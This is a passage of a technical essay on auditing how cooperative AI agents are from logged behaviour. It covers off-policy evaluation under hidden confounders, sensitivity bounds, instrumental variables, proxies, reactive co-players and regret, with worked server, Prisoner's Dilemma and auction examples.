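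A world model learned from a log is an elaborate outcome model without a correction term, so it inherits the log's gaps. If the server agent never took High in a scarce period, many models would fit the log equally well but predict different results for High there. Which one was learned would depend on the network's design. Held-out episodes wouldn't reveal the problem, because they have the same gap. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation between how well their models predicted held-out data and how accurately they estimated an agent's score.

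## Information the agent had and the log lacks

The estimators so far assume that there are no unlogged confounders, which are factors that influenced both the agent's action and the outcome. If the agent could see how busy the server was and the auditor can't, the outcomes logged after High may be a poor guide to what would happen if the agent always chose High.

### The assumption behind the estimates

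Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, use the standard name *sequential ignorability* for the assumption that there are no confounders. Let $W$ list the payoffs and later states that would follow every possible sequence of actions. The assumption is that in each period $t$

$$A_t \perp W \mid H_t,$$

where $A_t$ is the agent's action, $H_t$ is the recorded history and $\perp$ means "is independent of". In other words, among periods with the same recorded history, the agent's choice carries no information about how any of the choices would have turned out. An auditor can't test this from the log, which only has the result of the choice the agent made.

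Namkoong and colleagues think the assumption is almost always false when the logged policy is unknown. Doctors act on how a patient looks, which medical records rarely include, and automated systems at technology firms also use information the firms don't log.

A language-model agent's action depends only on its inputs, the model, the settings and random draws, so an auditor can list every place a confounder could be. This is harder to do for a doctor. If the auditor has the inputs, the model and the settings, and the random draws are independent of the environment, the assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds.

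A hidden input that affects the outcome only through the agent's choice is harmless, because it only makes the agent look more random. A hidden factor that affects outcomes but not the agent's choice isn't a confounder either. But Bennett and Kallus (2021), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it makes long episodes harder to evaluate, because the recorded state doesn't contain everything that affects what happens next.

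### Where confounders come from in deployed agents

User instructions are an obvious example of information the log may lack. A user might tell the server agent to hold back while colleagues are finishing a project, which is also when a High would hurt them most. The agent's memory may be missing from the log too. An agent that remembers a particular seller as easy to bargain with may open with a lower offer, and the seller's flexibility then affects both the offer and the final price.

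Tool results may be the most common information missing from the log. An agent might check a load monitor before every choice, while the log records the call but not the reading. The log may also lack private penalties. If the user faces one for finishing late, High is worth more to the agent that day, which biases the estimate of the agent's own payoff. Such a penalty could also explain a choice that looks generous.

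A model update can also be a confounder if the log records both versions as one policy and conditions changed at about the same time. For example, a greedy version might have run in a quiet month and a cooperative one in a busy month. An auditor who knew when the update happened would be able to see the problem from the dates in the log.

### A server with a hidden state

Suppose the resource is plentiful in half the periods and scarce in the other half, and the log doesn't record which is which.

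| | Plentiful | Scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Others' payoff after Low | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Others' payoff after High | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Propensity of High | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Highs expected in 1,000 periods | 90 | 10 |

If the agent always chose High, the others would get 1.2 on average. But their average after the logged Highs is (90 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.6) / 100 = 1.68. They actually got 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.68 ≈ 1.97, so the auditor estimates the benefit to others at 1.97 − 1.68 = 0.29 when it was 1.97 − 1.2 = 0.77.

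The self-normalised estimate of 1.68 has a standard error of only about 0.04, and a longer log would make the auditor more confident in the wrong number. A doubly robust estimator wouldn't help either, because its outcome model and its propensities would come from the same log.

The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Suppose a different agent's deadlines fall in busy periods, so it takes High 2% of the time when the resource is plentiful and 18% when it is scarce. The average after it takes High is 0.72, which makes High look worse than it is.

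| When the agent mostly takes High | Others' actual payoff | Estimated benefit to others | True benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource is plentiful | 1.97 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Resource is scarce | 1.87 | 1.15 | 0.67 |

The auditor would rank the two agents in the wrong order. The agent that avoids High when it would do the most harm would look less cooperative, because its log wouldn't show how harmful High can be.

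The baseline may also be wrong, because constant High is the selfish policy only if High gives the agent a higher payoff than Low in both plentiful and scarce periods. Suppose High gives the agent 1.6 when the resource is plentiful but 0.8 when it is scarce, compared with 1.0 for Low. A selfish agent that could see the state would take High only in plentiful periods. The others would then average 1.9, so the logged agent's benefit to them, measured against this policy, is about 0.07 instead of 0.77. An auditor who can't see the state would still pick constant High as the baseline, because it is the best policy for a selfish agent that doesn't know which periods are plentiful.

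Most research on confounded logs avoids this problem by assuming that the policy under evaluation uses only recorded information. Namkoong and colleagues make this assumption, as does *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026). It makes sense for a hospital that wants to automate decisions using its own records, but not for an audit of cooperativeness, because a selfish agent in the same position would have known what the audited agent knew.

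### Missing episodes and wrong payoffs

*Selection*, meaning which episodes reach the auditor, can bias an estimate even when no confounder influences the agent's choice of action. Suppose the agent takes High at random with probability 0.1, and its log of 1,000 periods has 50 Highs that left others with 1.8 and 50 that left them with 0.6. The true benefit to others is 0.72. Before handing over the log, the operator deletes 40 of the 50 Highs that left others with 0.6.

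The remaining Highs average 1.6 and the remaining periods average 1.975, so the estimated benefit falls to about 0.38. Deleting the agent's worst moments makes the agent look less cooperative, because selfish behaviour then looks less harmful. An operator who wanted a flattering result would delete 40 of the harmless Highs instead, which would raise the estimate to about 1.13.

With the true propensities, we can detect this problem but not correct it. The importance weights should average about 1 over the whole log. After either deletion they average 0.625, which is too far below 1 to be chance in a log of this size. The check would not detect the deletion if the operator had also deleted the same proportion of Lows.

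Even if the log contains every episode and everything the agent saw, it may have *mismeasured payoffs*, meaning wrong numbers for how others fared. If people who give up on a slow server never complain, a payoff based on complaints will be too high after the agent chooses High. An overstatement of 0.3 after High alone would lower the estimated benefit from 0.72 to 0.45, while an equal overstatement after both actions would cancel out.

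The log can also record the wrong action, such as the capacity the agent requested instead of the capacity it took. According to *Learning from the Unseen* (2026), using the recorded action in place of the true one generally biases the usual estimators. The paper's remedy uses the next recorded state, which holds further information about what the agent did.

### How bad it can get

Small amounts of confounding can add up over an episode. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a hidden coin decides the payoff, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever the agent does. Every policy is therefore worth 0.5. But the agent leans slightly towards one option when the coin is heads and away from it when the coin is tails. If those probabilities are $q = 0.586$ and $1-q = 0.414$, importance sampling from an unlimited log would value always choosing that option at

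$$\frac{q^T}{q^T + (1-q)^T}$$

after $T$ decisions. That is 0.59 for one decision and 0.97 for ten.

In that example, the same hidden coin affects the whole episode. Drawing a new confounder each period doesn't remove the problem. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) constructs two environments that produce identical logs but give the same policy different values. With ten decisions worth up to one point each, the values can differ by 9.8 out of a possible 10.

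A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data and the stated assumptions would determine it uniquely. With unrestricted confounding, the others' payoff under the baseline isn't identified, so the auditor needs better records or further assumptions.

### Recording inputs or propensities

The most direct remedy is to log everything the agent received, including the system instructions, messages, retrieved memories, tool results, model version and settings. The auditor can then separate plentiful periods from scarce ones. Rerunning the agent on an incomplete record is no substitute, because it would measure the agent's propensities without the missing input, which may differ from both 0.18 and 0.02.

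If the inputs are too private to share, the operator can instead record the propensity of each action when the agent takes it. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that importance sampling is then unbiased despite confounders, even if several policies produced the log. The reason is the same cancellation as before. If $u$ is the hidden information and $m(h,u,a)$ the others' average payoff, then

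$$\mathbb{E}_L\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(a \mid h)}{\pi_L(a \mid h,u)}\,y\right] = \sum_{h,u} p(h,u)\sum_a \pi^*(a \mid h)\,m(h,u,a),$$

which is the others' payoff under the baseline.

On the server, each High in a plentiful period gets a weight of 1/0.18 ≈ 5.6, and each High in a scarce one gets 1/0.02 = 50. The estimate is (90 × 5.56 × 1.8 + 10 × 50 × 0.6) / 1,000 = 1.2, and the benefit to others is 0.77. The effective sample size drops from 100 to 36 because the ten Highs from scarce periods now have half the total weight. A doubly robust estimator with these propensities is also right on average, but its standard error is about 0.17, compared with 0.13 for importance sampling, because the confounded outcome model is most wrong where the weights are largest.

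The result requires overlap in every hidden situation, so it fails if the agent never takes High when the resource is scarce. The baseline must also depend only on what the auditor can see. In this example the auditor could tell from the propensities when the resource was scarce, but in a real log many different situations could have the same propensity.

An auditor can't use an agent's written reasoning as a substitute for its inputs, because anything in the input can affect the agent's choice even if the reasoning doesn't mention it. If the reasoning mentions the load monitor, the auditor learns that the agent had a reading from it, but a reading the agent never mentions may still have affected its choice.

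### Sensitivity bounds

Without better records, an auditor can assume a limit on how much the hidden information changed the agent's behaviour and calculate the range of estimates consistent with that limit. Suppose each logged High could have had any propensity from 0.02 to 0.18. If the ten harmful Highs get the largest weight and the rest get the smallest, the others' estimated payoff when the agent always plays High is 1.20. Reversing the weights gives 1.79.

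*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) narrows such ranges by also requiring the propensities to be consistent with one another. On the server, this means the weights must average 1 over the log, which lowers the upper end to 1.73. The benefit to others is then between 0.23 and 0.77, so the auditor can say that the agent helped others but not by how much.

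The true value is at the edge of this range because the auditor happened to choose the right limits. With limits of 0.05 and 0.18, the range would run from 1.56 to 1.73 and exclude the true value of 1.2.

Kallus and Zhou express the limit as a single number $\Gamma$, which restricts how far the odds of an action can move once the hidden information is known:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_L(a \mid h,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_L(a \mid h,u)\big)}{\pi_L(a \mid h)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_L(a \mid h)\big)} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

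A $\Gamma$ of 1 means no confounding, and the server example requires a $\Gamma$ of about 5.4. Namkoong and colleagues define $\Gamma$ by comparing two hidden situations directly, which gives 10.8 for the same server, so anyone reporting $\Gamma$ has to specify which definition they used.

Kallus and Zhou prove that, for a given $\Gamma$, their bounds on long-run payoffs are as narrow as the data allow. They test the method on small artificial problems, including one where an agent on a three-by-three grid observes wind that the evaluator can't. The proof assumes that past actions don't affect the confounder. This assumption would fail on a server where heavy use makes the resource scarce. Without such a restriction, the bounds can widen exponentially with the number of decisions.

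Namkoong and colleagues get useful bounds by assuming that hidden information affects only one decision. They simulated sepsis patients whose first doctor uses facts missing from the record to decide whether to give antibiotics, and they set the true $\Gamma$ to 5. Their method ranked a policy of giving antibiotics above one of withholding them at any assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6. A simpler method that scales the weights up or down by $\Gamma$ could no longer rank the two policies at 1.75. The assumption might suit an agent that reads private instructions once and then follows a fully logged procedure, but not one that checks a hidden monitor at every step.

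These bounds concern a policy's average payoff. An auditor investigating one incident would want to know what might have happened in that episode under a different policy. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) adapts sensitivity analysis to that question for confounders that stay fixed throughout an episode.

An auditor can't determine the right $\Gamma$ from the log. With access to the agent, the auditor could roughly estimate it by adding plausible missing inputs, such as different load readings, and measuring how much the propensity of High changes.

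### Instrumental variables

An *instrumental variable* is something that changes the agent's action, is unrelated to the hidden information, and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose the operator shows the agent a reminder that High is available in a random half of the periods. If $z$ is 1 when the reminder appears and 0 otherwise, the estimated effect of High on the others is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[y \mid z=1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid z=0]}{P(\text{High} \mid z=1) - P(\text{High} \mid z=0)}.$$

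If the reminder raises the propensity of High by ten percentage points in both kinds of period, the others' average payoff falls by 0.08 and the estimated effect of High is −0.08/0.1 = −0.8. Their estimated payoff under High is therefore 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2, which is correct. If the reminder instead doubles the propensity, to 0.36 and 0.04, most of the extra Highs fall in plentiful periods and the estimated effect is −0.32. Their estimated payoff under High is then 1.68, which is as biased as it would be without randomising the reminder.

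*An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to long sequences of decisions. It rules out the problem above by assuming that the hidden information doesn't change the effect of the action, but that assumption is false on this server. In the paper's advertising application, the instrument is a company's random decision whether to bid for an advertising slot. Rivals' hidden bids help determine both whether the company's advertisement appears and whether the customer downloads a rival's app instead.

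Xu and colleagues tested their estimator in simulations with up to 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, and it had the smallest error in every case. Methods that ignored confounding stayed badly biased as the data grew. The simulated data met the estimator's requirement that the hidden factor and the action have separate, additive effects, so the results don't show how it performs when that assumption fails.

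If a company randomly assigns users to model versions, the assignment could serve as an instrument. However, a new version may also write more politely or reply faster, and either change could affect the outcome independently of the behavior being studied.

### Proxies for the missing information

A *proxy* is a recorded variable that reflects the hidden one imperfectly. Suppose the log has two speed readings, one from just before the agent's choice and one from just after. Each is "fast" 80% of the time when the resource is plentiful and 20% when it is scarce, and their errors are unrelated. Treating the later reading as the true state only lowers the estimate from 1.68 to 1.60. Using the two readings together removes the bias:

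| Earlier reading | Others' average payoff after High | Share of these Highs with a fast later reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.77 | 78.4% |
| Slow | 1.43 | 61.5% |

Between the two rows, the payoff falls by 0.02 for each percentage-point drop in the share of later readings that are fast. Over the whole log, that share is 50%. Continuing at the same rate from 61.5% to 50% lowers the payoff from 1.43 to 1.2, which is the correct answer.

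This requires that, given the true state, the agent's choice is unrelated to the later reading, and the earlier reading affects others' payoff only through the agent's choice. Statisticians call variables like these two readings *negative controls*. The first condition would fail if High slowed the server enough to change the later reading.

In a sequence, observations from different times can serve as the two proxies. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, prove that these proxies identify a policy's value if successive observations contain enough information about the hidden state. The approach fails if the state is drawn independently each period, because earlier observations then contain no information about it. They tested a related method on ten million simulated medical episodes of four decisions each. In a typical case,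 importance sampling became more biased as confounding increased and eventually ranked the wrong policy higher, while their estimate stayed accurate. They searched for harder cases and found one in which their estimates became very noisy.

Bennett and Kallus extend the approach beyond small sets of discrete states and find estimators with the lowest possible variance in large samples. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) uses proxies to build a corrected model of the environment. An auditor could also search for the baseline in that model.

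An agent's written reasoning may help here even though it is incomplete. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest using a doctor's notes as a proxy for the doctor's mood, and an agent's reasoning could similarly be a proxy for a missing tool result. It could replace the earlier speed measurement, since it may influence the agent's choice, but the auditor would still need something like the later measurement.

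### Hidden information on several sides

Co-players have private information too. *Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry* (2022) studies a principal who deals with agents whose private characteristics determine their unrecorded actions. These characteristics are confounders, and the paper proves that the principal's actions can serve as instruments because they change how the agents respond. An auditor might similarly use a buying agent's offers to learn about sellers, but only if the offers didn't depend on unlogged information about those sellers.

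*Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that a record of moves can mislead when several players act on hidden information. In its version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, hidden circumstances such as the strength of the evidence affect both the players' instincts and their prison sentences. In an environment where their instincts suit the circumstances, players who follow them betray each other 60% of the time and get an average payoff of 0. In another, where their instincts are exactly wrong, they betray each other only 40% of the time but get an average of −2.4.

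An auditor who counted betrayals would call the second pair more cooperative, although both of its players do worse. Instructing the players which moves to make wouldn't distinguish the environments, because the same instructed moves have the same average results in both. Maiti and Bareinboim prove that almost any stochastic game has such a pair of versions, with an arbitrarily large gap in payoffs. Their algorithms learn good strategies by playing the game repeatedly, so an auditor with only a log can't use them.

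## How other agents would have responded

If a buying agent had offered less for a bike, the seller might have refused, made a counteroffer or stopped dealing with that agent. A selfish agent's earnings would therefore have depended partly on how the other agents responded.

### Three assumptions about co-players

An auditor who changes the agent's behaviour on paper can make any of three assumptions about its co-players:

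- *Fixed actions*: they do exactly what they did in the log.
- *Fixed policies*: they follow the same rules as before, so they may react within an episode.
- *Adapting co-players*: they change their rules once they learn how the agent behaves, for example by renegotiating a contract or going elsewhere.

Suppose the server agent had taken more capacity. If the other users' actions were fixed, they would have sent the same requests however slow the server became. If their policies were fixed, users who normally wait when the server is slow would have waited more often. If they adapted, they might have started reserving capacity early or moved to another server. The formulas for own sacrifice and benefit to others assume fixed policies.

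Much of an action's effect can come from how agents respond to it afterwards. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but they estimate that it would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82 if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. They attribute 0.374 of that probability to what the clinician and the AI would have done differently afterwards, and 0.446 to the change in the patient's condition.

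Keeping all later actions as they were logged might not give 0.446, because the value of an early change can depend on what people do next. Many causal models fit the same data but disagree about what would have happened in a single episode, so the data alone don't determine these figures. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add an assumption about how chance enters. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) gives a related method for measuring the part of an effect that passes through chosen agents. An auditor might use it to separate buyers' reactions to a price cut from a rival seller's reaction.

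### A hundred rounds with a tit-for-tat partner

Suppose the audited agent plays 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with one partner. In each round, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The partner plays *tit-for-tat*: it cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. In the log, both cooperated in every round, so each earned 300 points.

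If we hold the partner's actions fixed, the agent could have earned 500 by defecting every time while the partner kept cooperating, so it appears to have given up 200.

With the partner's policy fixed, an agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. The best selfish plan is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 302. Defecting earlier also gains 2 at first, but the partner then defects in the next round. The agent loses 3 in that round if it goes back to cooperating, and 2 in every round that it keeps defecting.

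| Selfish alternative | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Own sacrifice | Benefit to partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect, partner's actions fixed | 500 | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Always defect, partner reacts | 104 | 99 | −196 | 201 |
| Defect only in the last round, partner reacts | 302 | 297 | 2 | 3 |

The sacrifice in the second row is negative, so always defecting isn't the self-interested baseline when the partner reacts. Depending on which of the other two rows is right, the same log came from an agent that was extremely generous or one that was prudently looking after itself.

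We can't tell from the log which account is right. The agent never defected, so the log doesn't show how the partner would have responded to a defection. A partner who would have cooperated whatever the agent did would have left the same record, and against that partner the sacrifice really is 200.

The result also depends on whether the agent knows when the game will end. If there is always more than a two-thirds chance of another round, no selfish plan beats constant cooperation with a tit-for-tat partner, so the sacrifice and the benefit are both zero.

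### Importance sampling with unknown co-players

If co-players' policies are fixed, their probabilities cancel from the importance weights, so the auditor can account for their reactions without knowing those policies.

Bowling, Johanson and colleagues (2008) used this cancellation in poker in *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling*. They wanted to estimate how well one strategy would do from hands the player had played with another, against opponents whose strategies were unknown. They also looked for ways to learn more from each hand, because luck matters so much in poker that it can take about 30,000 hands to tell a professional from an amateur.

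One method uses the fact that a poker player who folds is immediately out of the hand, so the record of a hand is enough to work out what the player would have lost by folding earlier. An auditor could similarly use the log of one negotiation to work out the result of walking away at any earlier point, provided that walking away really ends the matter.

Another method uses the fact that opponents can't see the player's private cards. They would have responded to the same bets in the same way if the player had held different cards, so one hand provides evidence about many possible hands. Likewise, a seller who can't see a buyer's price limit would give the same replies to the same offers whatever the limit was. The estimates for these other possible hands are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if the record is missing information, such as an opponent's folded cards.

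The cancellation doesn't create overlap. If the agent had defected by accident in 1% of rounds, only about one match in 270 would follow the best selfish plan exactly (0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.0037). An auditor who assumes that the partner responds only to the previous move could learn much more from the same log, because ten matches would contain about ten defections, nearly all followed by a response. But under that assumption, the auditor would miss a partner who forgives one defection and punishes a second.

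The co-players' probabilities also don't cancel if the co-players are copies of the audited agent. In two of the four runs of Project Deal, the same Claude model bargained for everyone. A baseline that replaces the model with a selfish version would change both sides of every deal, so the weights would need both sides' probabilities. Replacing every copy can also change the result, since one selfish agent earns 302 against a tit-for-tat partner, but two copies that always defect earn 100 each. An auditor should specify whether the baseline replaces one agent or every copy.

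### Regret when co-players respond

*Regret* is the extra payoff a player could have had by choosing differently. The standard definition holds the other side's actions fixed. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the player makes different moves but the other side still reacts to the original ones. They propose *policy regret*, which compares the player's payoff with what it would have earned if the other side had responded to those different moves.

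Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the player's payoff in round $t$ after moves $a_1$ to $a_t$, including the effect of any reactions to earlier moves. For alternatives that repeat one action $y$, the two definitions are

$$\text{regret} = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},y) - u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big],$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \max_y \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(y,\dots,y) - u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\big].$$

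Against the tit-for-tat partner, they rank the two simplest strategies in opposite orders:

| Strategy | Payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |

The defector has no regret because it provoked its partner into defecting, and a player earns nothing by cooperating with a partner who defects. Arora, Dekel and Tewari warn that a learning algorithm can keep its regret low this way, by making the alternatives look bad instead of choosing well. Own sacrifice is policy regret measured against a wider set of alternatives. If the player may switch to any policy, the two figures rise to 2 and 198.

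The two measures can also conflict when the other agent doesn't play tit-for-tat. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) constructs an environment in which any sequence of moves that does well on one measure must do badly on the other. It also proves that players can do well on both when everyone uses a low-regret learning algorithm that doesn't react too sharply to recent moves.

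*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) extends policy regret to alternative strategies that can react and change over time. When two tit-for-tat players meet, their standard regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but their regret under the new definition grows more slowly, so its average per round shrinks to zero. An auditor testing for standard regret would therefore conclude that these players were not acting in their own interest. Calibrated regret has the same limitation when it holds co-players' actions fixed.

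### Whether reciprocity is cooperation

How cooperative the agent in the 100-round log was depends on how cooperation is defined. Barnett and colleagues compare an agent with a self-interested one facing the same co-players. By that standard the agent barely cooperated, because a selfish agent would have left the partner only 3 points worse off. Willis and colleagues count behaviour as cooperative if it makes the group as a whole better off. The two players earned 600 points together, compared with 599 under the best selfish plan and 203 if the agent had always defected, so under this definition the agent cooperated fully.

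One argument for giving the audited agent credit is that reciprocity makes cooperation worthwhile for others. If the agent also plays tit-for-tat, a selfish partner would cooperate partly because the agent would retaliate against defection. A measure that takes the partner's policy as given ignores this contribution.

Cooperation in repeated dealings may last only as long as the other side can retaliate. An agent that treats a regular supplier well could still cheat a one-time customer, or someone who would never notice. All six language models in *CoopEval* defected when they played only once, so this cooperation may be a poor guide to how an agent treats strangers.

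Auditors can learn more from situations where retaliation is impossible, such as one-off deals and the last round of a series of known length. The agent in the example gave up 2 points by cooperating in round 100. This is weak evidence that it was motivated by more than self-interest, but only if it knew that the round was the last.

It seems best to report reciprocal behaviour separately. A company choosing an agent for long-term supply contracts might accept one that cooperates for selfish reasons, but a regulator protecting one-time customers would need evidence from one-time sales.

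### Co-players who learn

If the tit-for-tat partner would refuse a second 100-round contract after a betrayal at the end of the first, defecting in round 100 would gain 2 points but lose a contract worth at least 300. A selfish agent that expected this would cooperate throughout the first contract, so the observed agent's sacrifice in that contract would be zero instead of 2 points.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies co-players who choose a new policy for each episode after seeing the learner's policies up to that point. If $f(\pi)$ is the co-players' response to a policy $\pi$, a log made under $\pi_L$ contains evidence only about $f(\pi_L)$. The auditor needs $f(\pi^*)$, which more entries made under $\pi_L$ would not reveal.

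Even a learner who is free to experiment may be unable to find the best policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that co-players with unlimited memory can make any learner's policy regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes, because they can punish the learner forever for its first policy. Learning becomes practical if co-players remember only a limited number of episodes, follow a fixed rule, and respond similarly to similar policies.

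An auditor with logs from several versions of an agent could adopt the same assumptions. But assuming that similar policies get similar responses helps little if every version was cooperative and the baseline is very selfish. The auditor then needs either a model of how co-players choose their policies, such as an equilibrium model, or an experiment. The experiment would have to run a more selfish agent for long enough that people noticed and changed their behaviour, and some of them would lose money.

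### Agents that share a market

The entries in a log may also affect one another. Suppose a shopping agent serves 100 people who each want one of 50 discounted tickets, and a discount is worth $10 to each of them. The agent reserves tickets for ten randomly chosen people the moment sales open, and all ten get one. The other 90 people get the remaining 40 tickets. The average gain across all 100 people is $5.

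The agent sacrificed nothing by not always reserving immediately. If it had reserved immediately for everyone, there would still have been only 50 tickets, and the average gain would still have been $5 per person. But an auditor who treats the 100 sessions as independent would estimate that reserving immediately is worth $10 per person, so the agent would appear to have sacrificed $5 per person.

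Statisticians call it *interference* when the outcome for one unit, such as a session, depends on what happened to other units. In *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Off-Policy Evaluation in Two-sided Markets*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2022) deal with interference in ride-sharing. They divide a city into eight regions, in each of which a company may or may not subsidise drivers. A subsidy in one region draws drivers away from neighbouring regions and changes where drivers will be later.

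Weighting each region separately gives a biased estimate because it ignores the neighbouring regions. Weighting all eight regions together avoids that bias but wastes most of the data. In the application, the company in effect decided each region's subsidy by coin flip, so a policy of subsidising everywhere would match only one period in 256.

Shi and colleagues compromise by assuming that a region's outcome depends only on its own situation and subsidy and on the averages of these for its neighbours. This is a *mean-field approximation*. For a region with three neighbours, one period in 16 would match the policy of subsidising everywhere. They combine the resulting smaller weights with an outcome model in a doubly robust estimator.

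The approximation is plausible for taxis because a driver can reach only an adjacent region within one period, and Shi and colleagues describe ways to test it from the data. Online markets have no geography to define neighbours, and a price cut by one agent might affect every seller of the same product, so the auditor would have to decide who counts as a neighbour before using the method.

### Which alternatives the log must cover

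Even without interference or learning, a log of several players may lack the evidence needed to judge one of them. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) shows this with a one-round game in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. The table gives the agent's payoffs. However long the log is, it covers only three of the four combinations of actions, and the payoff for the fourth could be either 0 or 1.

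| | Co-player chooses $b_1$ | Co-player chooses $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Agent chooses $a_2$ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

An agent that chose $a_1$ against a co-player who chose $b_1$ sacrificed nothing if the missing payoff is 0 and 0.75 if it is 1, and an auditor can't tell which payoff is correct.

Cui and Du were trying to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no player gains by switching alone. The equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$ if the missing payoff is 0 and $(a_2,b_2)$ if it is 1. They prove that a log covering only equilibrium play isn't enough to find it. The log must also cover *unilateral deviations*, meaning every alternative policy for each player while the other keeps to the equilibrium. With that coverage, their algorithm's error is at most about

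$$\sqrt{\frac{C^* S A B H^3}{n}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of actions open to each player, $H$ is the horizon, $n$ is the number of episodes, and $C^*$ is larger when the log covers the deviations poorly.

Later work found that this requirement is sometimes too strict. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that it applies in the worst case, but in some games a log needs to cover only the deviations that might be best. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) points out that the requirement is circular, because you have to know the equilibrium to check whether the log is good enough to find it.

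Auditing a single agent is easier because the relevant co-player policies are the ones that produced the log, so the auditor doesn't have to find an equilibrium first. The log needs to cover the audited agent's alternatives against those policies. It needs to cover the co-players' alternatives only if the auditor also wants to know whether the co-players were acting in their own interest. For games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Abe and Kaneko, 2020) develops doubly robust estimators of how far both players are from equilibrium.

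Coverage is hardest to get when a threat keeps everyone cooperating. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) proves that an equilibrium can't be learned from data if a player can deviate into a situation that the data don't cover. For example, if two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, their log doesn't include any responses to defection. Each player has a selfish reason to cooperate because the other would retaliate, but the log contains no evidence of that threat.

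## Inferring an agent's objectives with structural econometrics

Economists often have to predict behaviour that their data don't contain. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has rarely changed it, so past sales don't show what a lower tax would do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Gillingham and colleagues worked out what car owners wanted from their choices under the high tax, then calculated what the same people would do under lower ones.

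*Structural econometrics* uses a *structural model*, which explains logged actions as choices made under stated objectives, beliefs and constraints. An auditor could assume that an agent was pursuing some objective, infer that objective from the log, set its concern for others to zero, and solve for what the agent would then have done. This can work even if the log contains few examples of selfish behaviour, because the model predicts that behaviour, but the prediction is accurate only if the model's assumptions are.

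### From a bid to a value

The method is simplest in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A lower bid is less likely to win but leaves more profit if it does. Suppose an agent has one rival, whose bid is below $b$ with probability $G(b)$. If the item is worth $v$ to the agent and it cares only about its own profit, it maximises $(v-b)\,G(b)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

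$$v = b + \frac{G(b)}{G'(b)}.$$

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong based a method on this kind of equation in 2000. The auditor estimates $G$ and its slope from the logged bids, then puts each bid into the equation to get the bidder's value. These values let the auditor work out how the bidders would behave under other auction rules. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) describes this inversion as the idea behind existing economic work on inferring bidders' values.

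The rules of a single auction determine what follows from the bids, so the auditor does not have to estimate transitions unless a bid affects later auctions, for example by using up a budget. The auditor does need the rivals' bids, which a buying agent's own log may lack.

Suppose the rival's bids are spread evenly between $0 and $50. The equation then becomes $v = 2b$, so an agent that bid $20 appears to value the item at $40. But if the user's instructions show that the item was worth $60, a selfish agent would have bid $30. A bid of $20 would be best for an agent that cared as much about the rival's profit as its own, assuming the rival bids selfishly.

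Compared with bidding $30, the $20 bid costs the agent $2 on average. The rival gains $5 and the seller loses $5. An auditor who used only the equation would miss this, because the equation converts each bid into the value at which that bid would be selfish. To detect cooperation, the auditor has to learn the agent's value from another source.

### Choices with later consequences

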